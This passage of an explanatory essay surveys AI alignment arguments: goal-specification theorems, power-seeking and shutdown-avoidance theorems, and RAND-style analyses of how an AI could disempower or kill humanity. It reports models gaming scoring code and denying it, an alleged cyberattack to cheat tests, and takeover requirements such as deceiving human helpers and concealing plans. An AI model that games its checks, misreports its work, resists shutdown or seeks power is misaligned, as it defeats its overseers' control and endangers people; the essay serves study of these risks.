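| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 2.4 terabytes |

Making the baseline ten billion times smaller multiplies the requirement by only about eight, because it depends on the baseline's logarithm. But making attainability a million times smaller multiplies the requirement by a million. It therefore becomes prohibitive only if specific outcomes are extremely hard to attain, or if safe outcomes are far rarer than what people ordinarily call rare.

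Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome includes every request, log and test result the agent will ever see. They also think any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need to list alternatives, "perhaps millions or billions" of them. That would take millions of terabytes, far more than anyone could supply.

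The estimate of terabytes is doubtful, because the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not directly on how long it takes to write an outcome down. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough to identify a safe one, even if describing each outcome took a terabyte. For *D* to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion).

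That is less absurd than it looks, because nearly all possible records of that length are noise, and a power station whose sensors produce only noise is probably not safe. But a designer could exclude most of the noise with a short rule, such as requiring the logs to be readable. The first theorem doesn't account for rules like this.

Supplying enough bits wouldn't make the agent safe either. The theorem gives the least information a safe goal needs, and a designer could provide ten times that much, all of it about outcomes that never become attainable. The formula also gives an upper limit on the agent's average true reward. With half of the 2.3 million bits, that reward couldn't exceed about 0.31 and might be much lower.

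### When similar outcomes have similar values

The first theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent. Under that assumption, knowing that people hate one outcome doesn't help predict how they feel about another that differs only in when one email was sent. But people's preferences about such similar outcomes are related. The no-free-lunch average has a similar weakness.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for outcomes that come in groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true value, and the agent knows what the groups are, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help it predict another's. The formula stays the same except that *p* is now the highest attainability of any group. Suppose a group contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least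 one is attainable is about one in a thousand, so the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300, or less than 300 bytes.

The researchers don't expect generalisation to help this much, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in similar circumstances. In the extreme case, every outcome in a group is attainable in exactly the same circumstances, provided the agent's actions have certain results. The group is then no easier to attain than any one of its members, so the number of bits doesn't fall.

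This is plausible for outcomes that differ in a trivial detail, but people also care about much broader groups of outcomes. "A good crop and nobody hurt" includes outcomes for both hot and cold years, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If that group's attainability were one half, the formula would require fewer than five bits. The theorem would still be true, but it would give no reason to think that specifying a safe goal is hard.

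However, the second theorem assumes the agent already knows the groups, and describing them could be most of the work of specifying the goal. "Nobody hurt" is a short phrase for a very complicated set of outcomes. The agent would have to know whether it covers a worker who develops a cough in ten years, or a grower who can no longer get into her own greenhouse. A machine with no human concepts would need a lot of information to classify these outcomes as people do.

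### Changing the goal and limiting the agent

These theorems assume that the designer writes the goal once, before the agent learns about its environment, and never revises it, though real designers do revise goals. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix any particular fault once they have found it, but object that there are too many possible faults to list in advance. A designer who kept supplying information wouldn't need to list them. The researchers suggest that the agent could receive feedback as it works, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn what people want from the environment. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. To prevent one, the correction has to arrive before the agent does something irreversible, and the agent has to accept it.

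The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which no trained machine does exactly. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training errors guarantee some gap between a model's behaviour and its objective, however good the objective is. A general learner might therefore optimise too poorly for the theorem to apply, but falling short of its proxy wouldn't in itself bring it closer to what people want. Maier and colleagues worry that strong enough optimisation could turn small gaps into failures of the kind described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

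The third theorem in Marklund and colleagues is about agents that people limit on purpose. It starts with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or what people want. The limited agent chooses among these with probabilities that maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from choosing among them evenly).

The number λ sets how strongly the agent favors proxy reward. Suppose the proxy scores one of two watering schedules at 1 and the other at 0. The agent picks the higher-scoring schedule about 52% of the time when λ is 0.1, about 73% of the time when λ is 1, and almost always when λ is 10.

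A suitably limited agent can provably do better than any agent that knows nothing, even if its proxy carries very little information. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero will achieve this, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. A slight preference for high scores helps on average because the scores partly track the true reward and the noise is unrelated to it. An agent that searches much harder may instead find the outcomes where the noise is largest.

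Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. It is encouraging because it means a goal can be useful long before it is complete. But the theorem doesn't tell a company how to find the right λ, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Companies already limit their models in a similar way by penalising them for moving too far from the pre-trained model or by stopping training early. These limits also reduce what a machine can achieve, so a company hoping for a cancer cure would be tempted to relax them.

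### Does a machine that understands language already know what people want?

Designers no longer have to write every goal as a formula. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs built around a language model that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. You could tell such an agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones. It wouldn't turn a red brick upside down, because its language model can distinguish that from stacking. If you wanted it to win the boat race, you would say so, and it would have no reason to circle the lagoon.

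In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) applies this reply to a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A superintelligent machine is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that single aim. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad accepts that a machine's goals may be slightly wrong, such as placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect goals so wrong that the machine would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve them.

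This reply is compatible with the theorems. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people like and fear, so it may already contain the millions of bits in the worked example. It also has human concepts such as "hurt", which the second theorem assumes. If millions of terabytes were required, writing alone couldn't supply them, but that figure depends on safe outcomes being as rare, and as hard to describe in groups, as Marklund and colleagues suppose.

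Yudkowsky has long argued that a wish is more complicated than it sounds. In his 2007 parable, an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump grants wishes literally, and a wish to get a relative out of a burning building goes badly wrong. Critics have taken the common sense of language models as evidence against him. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an online debate, includes the claim that these models are "safe-ish genies" that do what you intend.

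Yudkowsky replies that he always expected a superintelligence to understand people extremely well. His parable is about how much information a machine's preferences, rather than its beliefs, must contain. He guesses more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, a range that includes the 2.3 million in the worked example. He adds that the parable doesn't address how hard it is to put that information there. A machine could answer every question about the burning building correctly and still choose its actions by some other standard.

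Including only some of the information might not be enough. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence with a few humanlike values won't necessarily set aside part of the future for people. It would have to care about people in the right way, which the site calls "a narrow target". As with their larger claim about goals, it is unclear how narrow the target is for a machine trained on human writing.

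Critics of Yudkowsky answer that language models both understand instructions and usually carry them out as intended, which is evidence about their motivation as well as their knowledge. This is a good answer for ordinary requests, but the models behave worse when they can score highly without doing what the user intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that models exploited bugs in the scoring code even though they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. This makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o much weaker evidence, because he asked the model what it would do and didn't test what it did.

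Clearer instructions don't reliably solve the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR results in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions. The rate was still 80% when METR added a plain request not to cheat, and 95% when it instead asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that instructions substantially reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. In one of its tests, a model recording its sales on the last day of the quarter could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

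The same researchers compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%. It isn't clear that greater capability itself makes this worse. Rogero describes studies with conflicting results, including one in which more capable models cheated less.

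Thorstad would be right to point out that most of this cheating is far less harmful than giving everyone tumours, but it can be much more serious than a false sales record. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. The models could presumably have explained why nobody would want them to do that.

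Language understanding may also protect us less from a general learner than from the language agents Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss. They argue that the model inside a language agent would find it hard to pursue a secret plan, partly because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change while the agent works. The model would have to write the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A machine that learned continually could change its weights while it worked. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, which would give companies a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead.

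## Would learners with different goals all seek power?

Nobody can yet be sure which goal a general learner would end up with, but some of its behaviour might still be predictable. A machine that grows tomatoes and a machine that proves theorems have different goals, but both could benefit from more electricity, and neither can achieve its goal if someone dismantles it.

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems are likely to share a few "basic drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to his thesis, some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five. A tomato-growing machine would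 have these reasons to want them:

- Survival: if it still exists next year, it can work on next year's crop.
- Keeping its goal: if somebody changes its goal to lettuce, there will probably be fewer tomatoes.
- Better thinking: it will make fewer mistakes about vents, pests and prices.
- Better technology: it will get more tomatoes from the same water and heat.
- Resources: land, energy and computing power all allow it to grow more.

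Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't normally have an urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want.

The thesis is worrying because it applies to goals that sound harmless. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. Even a small goal may not prevent this, since a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check the count. But that would happen only if checking didn't conflict with any of the machine's other goals, and a slight preference for saving electricity would soon make it stop.

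Bostrom gives many exceptions himself. Thinking better isn't always worth the effort. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with equally powerful rivals may also find that collecting more resources isn't worth it. The thesis is most alarming when applied to a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

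### Three crops out of four

Suppose a machine has to choose one crop to plant in a greenhouse. It can sow tomatoes today, or wait a week for cucumber, pepper and lettuce seed, by which time the tomato seed will have spoiled. If you know nothing about what the machine wants, each of the four crops is equally likely to be its favourite, so waiting is the right choice three times in four. This is true even if the machine doesn't like waiting, because waiting is the only way to get the other three crops.

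Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define "most goals" precisely by taking one goal and considering every way to rearrange its values. Suppose the machine values tomatoes at 10, cucumbers at 3, peppers at 2 and lettuce at 1, so it sows tomatoes. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the crops. Tomatoes get the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the machine waits. Any four different numbers give the same count.

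The general theorem applies when one action opens up a set of possible futures that includes a copy of everything a second action opens up, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. In that case, for any goal, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

The researchers define the power of a position as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many goals. If the machine's value for each crop is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a single crop is worth ½ on average. The best of *n* crops is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the best of three is worth ¾. The machine therefore has more power if it waits than if it commits to one crop.

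*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's own explanation of the theorems, applies the idea to noughts and crosses. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action.) If every final position is equally likely to be the player's favourite, then at one point in the game a move that leaves five final positions open has a 50% chance of being best, while each move that ends the game at once has a 10% chance. MDPs usually represent being switched off as a single final state, so it is the best outcome under very few goals.

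The advantage depends on how much the agent cares about the future. An agent that cared only about the coming week would compare a week of tomato seedlings with a week of bare soil, and would be equally likely to prefer either. The more powerful position also isn't always the better choice. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the step towards more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, an airport gives access to far more places than a local road, but going there would only delay someone travelling to the next town.

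The theorems also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see everything relevant, and that it acts optimally. Real tasks rarely fit these assumptions. The researchers conjecture that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

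In May 2023 Turner added a note calling his explanation "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorems treat an agent's reward as its goal. The CoinRun agent, which earned its reward from the coin but ran past it, shows why that is a serious problem. However, the counting argument can be restated using whatever goal a learner ends up with, and Turner's objection doesn't apply to this version.

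Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumptions that the agent acts optimally and sees everything. It asks instead whether the agent's makers can retarget it, meaning change which outcome it pursues by changing a setting such as the reward. If the makers could aim a clumsy greenhouse machine at any of the four crops equally easily, three of the four settings would make it wait, even if it then grew the crop badly. But this still counts every setting equally, even though companies choose their settings deliberately.

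### What a randomly chosen agent would want

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looked for a result that depends less on the agent's surroundings. His agent gives each final outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it wants that outcome, and takes the course of action with the highest expected utility. He calls its goal randomly generated if the process that produced the goal meets three conditions:

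1. Swapping utilities between outcomes always gives an equally likely goal.
2. The process doesn't rule out any range of goals in advance.
3. It has no chance of producing an agent that values every outcome equally.

These conditions are meant to represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants. For example, they leave open whether a typical agent likes nearly every outcome or hardly any.

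Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without money, a machine can make any one of them 50% likely and the others 25% each. With money, it can make any one of them 80% likely and the others 10% each. Money extends the machine's options in every direction, and Tarsney proves that a randomly generated agent will then choose the money with probability 1.

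It will also take risks to get the money. If the machine values the three outcomes at 1, ½ and 0, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × ½ = 0.625 without money and 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.85 with it. Suppose an attempt to get the money has a probability *p* of producing the worst outcome. The attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × 0.85 > 0.625,

which means the machine would accept a risk of up to about 26%.

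Tarsney's result is weaker when a position adds some options without improving on all the old ones. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose that position, but not certain to. This covers several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed machine can only do nothing, while a surviving machine can also do nothing but usually has other options. A machine that learns a new fact can always ignore it, so free information never reduces its options. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, proved a closely related theorem.

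But most real choices involve giving something up, and here Tarsney has a negative result. Take four possible outcomes and two paths. On the first path, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. On the second, it can make one outcome 50% likely, and the others get a sixth each. The best expected utility on each path depends on the kind of agent:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
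|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent needs protection from the one outcome it dislikes, and the second needs a better chance of the one it likes. Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all random agents to be of either kind. He proves that, however we define power, no ranking of every possible position by power can reliably predict which position a random agent will choose. To predict many choices, we would first have to know something about the agent's goals.

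### When nearly complete control is within reach

These trade-offs matter less when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal. With it, the hard-to-please agent in the table would double its expected utility from ½ to 1, so it would accept almost a 50% risk of getting nothing. The easy-to-please agent would gain nothing, because it can already avoid the only outcome it dislikes.

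Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents of this kind, unless their prospects are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking power are very large. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world with many strong rivals, where a bid for power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life.

The argument therefore applies more to a general learner than to most machines. A greenhouse controller with eight actions never faces a choice that could lead to control of the world. A general learner's options grow as it learns. At first it might resemble Sutskever's eager student, who would have no hope of gaining power. Later, with the same goal, it might have mastered finance, programming and persuasion.

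Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would stop as soon as it expected to do better by other means. Years of good behavior from a weak learner would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it had a real chance of taking over.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. A misaligned machine and people might well be in that position, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power requires disempowering others.

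### Why Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis states the first claim, from which he infers the second. An argument for existential catastrophe, such as the six-premise one by Joe Carlsmith that Thorstad examines, depends on the third.

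Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Far fewer people rob banks than want a salary. Very few want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

Thorstad thinks a machine would need very unusual values to go that far. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that the gain outweighs the harm. Suppose a machine counts human disempowerment as −1,000 and each extra tonne of tomatoes as +1. It wouldn't take over to produce 500 extra tonnes, but it would to produce a million. A fixed penalty might restrain a learner at first and fail later, when the learner had found ways to grow far more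 tomatoes. A firm refusal to disempower people, whatever the gain, wouldn't have this weakness.

Thorstad also uses Turner's counting method to argue against the theorems. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Eighteen of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers give a crime the highest value, the same count as for waiting in the greenhouse. It would be silly to conclude that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because the number of possible crimes hardly affects the chance that someone with his upbringing will want to commit one.

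Another of his objections concerns machines that avoid being switched off. Suppose designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge collection of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep forever. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most goals favour going there. Designers could then make AI safe just by telling machines about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A sensible machine would see hardly any difference between one state of counting sheep and another. If so, we can infer little about what the machine will choose from the number of states, and we can't conclude that it would avoid being switched off just because "off" is one state among many.

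Thorstad's objections largely defeat the counting argument as a guide to real machines, but there is a simpler reason to expect a machine to find survival useful. Companies build machines to do things, and a machine built to grow tomatoes can't grow them while it is switched off or doing something else. The same is true of most goals that anyone would actually give a machine, so this argument doesn't depend on counting hypothetical goals. But it supports only the claim that survival and power would help, not any claim about how far a machine would go to get them.

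### A superintelligence with random desires

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is sceptical in a more limited way in *Instrumental Divergence*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence called Sia has desires picked at random, and asks how she would behave.

Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the milk.

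Some people reply that everything would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something you don't want, so this reply assumes we know what Sia wants. He adds that power is useful by definition if we define it as a cost-free ability to achieve your ends. But cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard them.

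If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options with different expected results. But Gallow finds three biases in her choices. She leans towards options that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average of good and bad results and so tends to be middling, while a sure thing is more often the best or worst option. She also leans towards keeping her present desires and towards options that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

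The three biases could be very small. Gallow calls Sia biased toward a choice if she has a better than 1 in *N* chance of making it when there are *N* options, so with ten options, an 11% chance would count. He thinks Sia is very unlikely to take steps to eliminate other agents. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, adds that disempowering people might even reduce her options by leaving her fewer agents to interact with.

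Gallow's negative results depend, though, on the strange assumption that how much Sia wants one possible history of the world is unrelated to how much she wants another, even if the two are almost identical. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem about proxy rewards had a similar weakness. An agent that wants tomatoes will value many histories for the same reason, and money could help it reach a lot of them. Tarsney's conditions allow for goals like this. So Gallow's finding of no bias towards resources is only weak evidence that a real machine wouldn't seek them.

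### From random goals to trained ones

Treating a learner's goal as random reflects our ignorance of what the goal will be, not how training works. Companies choose what to train a learner on, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If training reliably gave learners the values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, it wouldn't matter how many other possible goals would lead a learner to seek power.

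But we can't assume that training will do this. Thorstad has his scruples because he is human and grew up among people. A learner that starts from human writing may pick up similar scruples, but Byrnes argued that an agent that learns mainly by trial and error might understand them without sharing them. The cheating METR found shows that even language models don't always act on what they know people want.

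Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it, so the possibility of aversion needn't reverse the prediction. But a company that had trained its machine to avoid seeking power could reasonably expect it to be less inclined to seek power than a random agent. How much less would depend on whether the training still worked when the machine had far more to gain.

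In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the theorems by considering only the goals that fit an agent's training rewards. They found that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is still likely to avoid being switched off in a new situation. This is closer to the real problem, since the CoinRun experiments showed that several goals can fit the same training. But their model treats an agent's preferences about new outcomes as largely arbitrary, and Thorstad would object to that too. Earlier learning can shape those preferences, just as a child who has never been inside a bank already has some idea of whether it would be wrong to rob one.

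*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, which avoids the need to count goals. But it concedes that if we know the direction of this effect but not its size, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". A learner with a reason to seek power could also have a much stronger reason not to.

Still, uncertainty about the prediction isn't enough to dismiss the danger. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more informative to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has little chance of success and would lose a lot by failing. Nobody can calculate that probability without well-founded assumptions about the agent's goals.

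The theorems establish that more power is often useful to an agent that chooses its actions purely for their results, and that for many possible goals, such an agent would find near-absolute power worth considerable risks. The argument still assumes that a trained learner would choose this way, that it would have no scruples strong enough to stop it, that it would gain power at people's expense, and that it could succeed. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, but a machine without his scruples would still need the ability to seize power.

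## What would a learner need in order to kill or disempower everyone?

A short argument seems to show that a general learner would have all the ability a takeover requires:

1. A general learner can learn any task a person could learn.
2. People learn to persuade others, break into computers, design machines and command armies.
3. So a general learner can learn to do all of these.
4. A machine that had learned all of these could take over the world.

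The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support. No person has ever taken over the world, so we can't assume it is a task a person could learn. A defender could answer that no single person knows everything an army or a government knows, but copies of one learner could fill every post. That strengthens the argument, but large organisations of clever people have tried to conquer continents and failed. The argument still needs a reason to expect the machine to do better, such as skill far beyond any person's, or copies that work together much better than people do.

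### Practising for a takeover

A general learner would find some of these skills much easier to practise than others. A learner that answered customers' questions could practise persuasion millions of times a day and measure its success by sales. It could practise breaking into computers on machines its owner had set aside, and would know at once whether it had got in. Engineering would take longer, because the learner would have to test new machines in real dust and heat. It would have to practise military command in war games, and because people write the rules of those games, it might master them without learning much about war. After years of training, it might be more persuasive than any person but still bad at commanding an army.

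Nobody can rehearse a whole takeover, so success would depend on skills carrying over from other work or from simulations. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 99% chance overall, each step would need about a 99.95% chance. The machine would be much more dangerous if it could hide a failure and try again. With two tries at each step, each step would have a 99.75% chance of working, and the whole plan would have about a 95% chance.

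People sometimes succeed at something nobody has done before. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after Apollo 10 had flown most of the route and the astronauts had practised the landing in simulators. A learner could also practise the parts of a plan separately. But a takeover would also depend on how governments responded, and nobody has a simulator that reliably predicts that. Abilities can carry over to new situations, as when the CoinRun agent could still dodge enemies after researchers moved the coin. But that was a much smaller change from training than a learner trained in customer service would face in attempting a takeover.

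A learner would also need to turn its skill into power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, distinguishes intelligence from resources and authority. A machine that had studied every battle in history would still have no soldiers until people agreed to obey it or it deceived those whom soldiers already obeyed. It could perhaps earn money, but learning alone wouldn't give it ownership of a power station. The Sienickis add that a machine that can only produce text can still have a large influence if people act on what it writes.

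### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

Warnings about extinction often leave out how it would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) complains of a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from today's systems to a catastrophic threat. In May 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to work through some of the steps. They were Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, and Michael Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

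The researchers hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

Killing everyone is a very demanding standard. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000. Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to leave fewer than 5,000.

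It also matters where the survivors are. If they were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never find another. But people would try to isolate themselves in groups, and some groups might escape entirely. If 1,000 communities cut themselves off and an attacker had an independent 99% chance of reaching each one, its chance of reaching them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. It would need a 99.93% chance of reaching each one to have a 50% chance of reaching them all. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since a method that worked against one community might work against most of them, but the attacker would still have to reach the most remote and best-prepared communities.

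The RAND researchers considered three threats. Their verdicts, some of which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the full study, were quite different:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
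- **Pathogens.** They couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle was that an attacker would have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate-altering gases.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", though they found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

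The third verdict comes close to refuting their hypothesis. It means that extinction is physically possible, and that the difficulty is organising a huge industrial effort and hiding its purpose from governments that monitor such gases. A general learner might become very good at both. Vermeer still thinks that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out, and that none could happen by accident.

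Looking at one threat at a time may also make extinction seem harder than it is. The study acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Critics object that a superintelligence isn't limited to the three known threats in the study. That's true, but nobody can estimate how hard an unknown method would be, so the objection shows only that the study can't prove we are safe.

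### The four requirements

The researchers concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. **An aim of extinction.** People would fight to survive, so killing all of them would take a sustained effort.
2. **Control of key physical systems.** These might be chemical plants or the means to launch weapons.
3. **Human help and concealment.** The machine would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
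4. **The ability to carry on without people.** It would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse, because it would still have survivors to find.

The researchers concluded that AI would fail if it lacked any of these. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create AI that had all four, perhaps unintentionally. He also points out that having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics would reduce the risk of extinction, whether or not AI was the cause.

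Breaking into computers would give a learner control of only some physical systems, because others, such as hand-operated valves, need a person to work them. Robots could change this. RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. A machine that took over robots people had already bought wouldn't need to build its own. RAND also thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

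*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, says that AI can at present cause physical harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Each of them might refuse or tell someone, but most wouldn't have to know what they were helping with. For example, a contractor who installs a pump rarely asks what the factory is for. Some people have also tried to carry out what they thought were the wishes of an AI system they believed was sentient. This is evidence that a machine could find a few helpers, but not that it could recruit enough people to staff a chemical industry.

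### Power, chips and repairs

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and make and install replacement parts. An essay from AI Impacts puts the lifetime of the specialised chips that run AI at about five to seven years, and describes their supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created. A machine that killed everyone before it could do all this work itself would eventually stop working too. The RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion about a pandemic, writing that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

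Such a machine would lack what Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called self-sufficiency in a January 2026 essay. By her definition, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the buildings and the power supply. To grow, the systems would also need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry and geomagnetic storms.

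It is hard to say where this list ends. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* estimates what a machine economy would need by taking tables of what each American industry buys from the others and replacing the human workers with robots and computers. Chip factories need refined silicon and machine tools, robots need parts made from many other materials, and transporting all of this requires maintained roads. A self-sufficient machine might need a simpler economy than ours, since it wouldn't have to produce food or clothes, but it would still need a large part of heavy industry.

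Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how close self-sufficient AI is. Cotra guesses that keeping the world's AI systems running currently takes tens of millions of people. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

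Part of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their intelligence, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. Human hands can feel how hard they are gripping, and a cut finger heals. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

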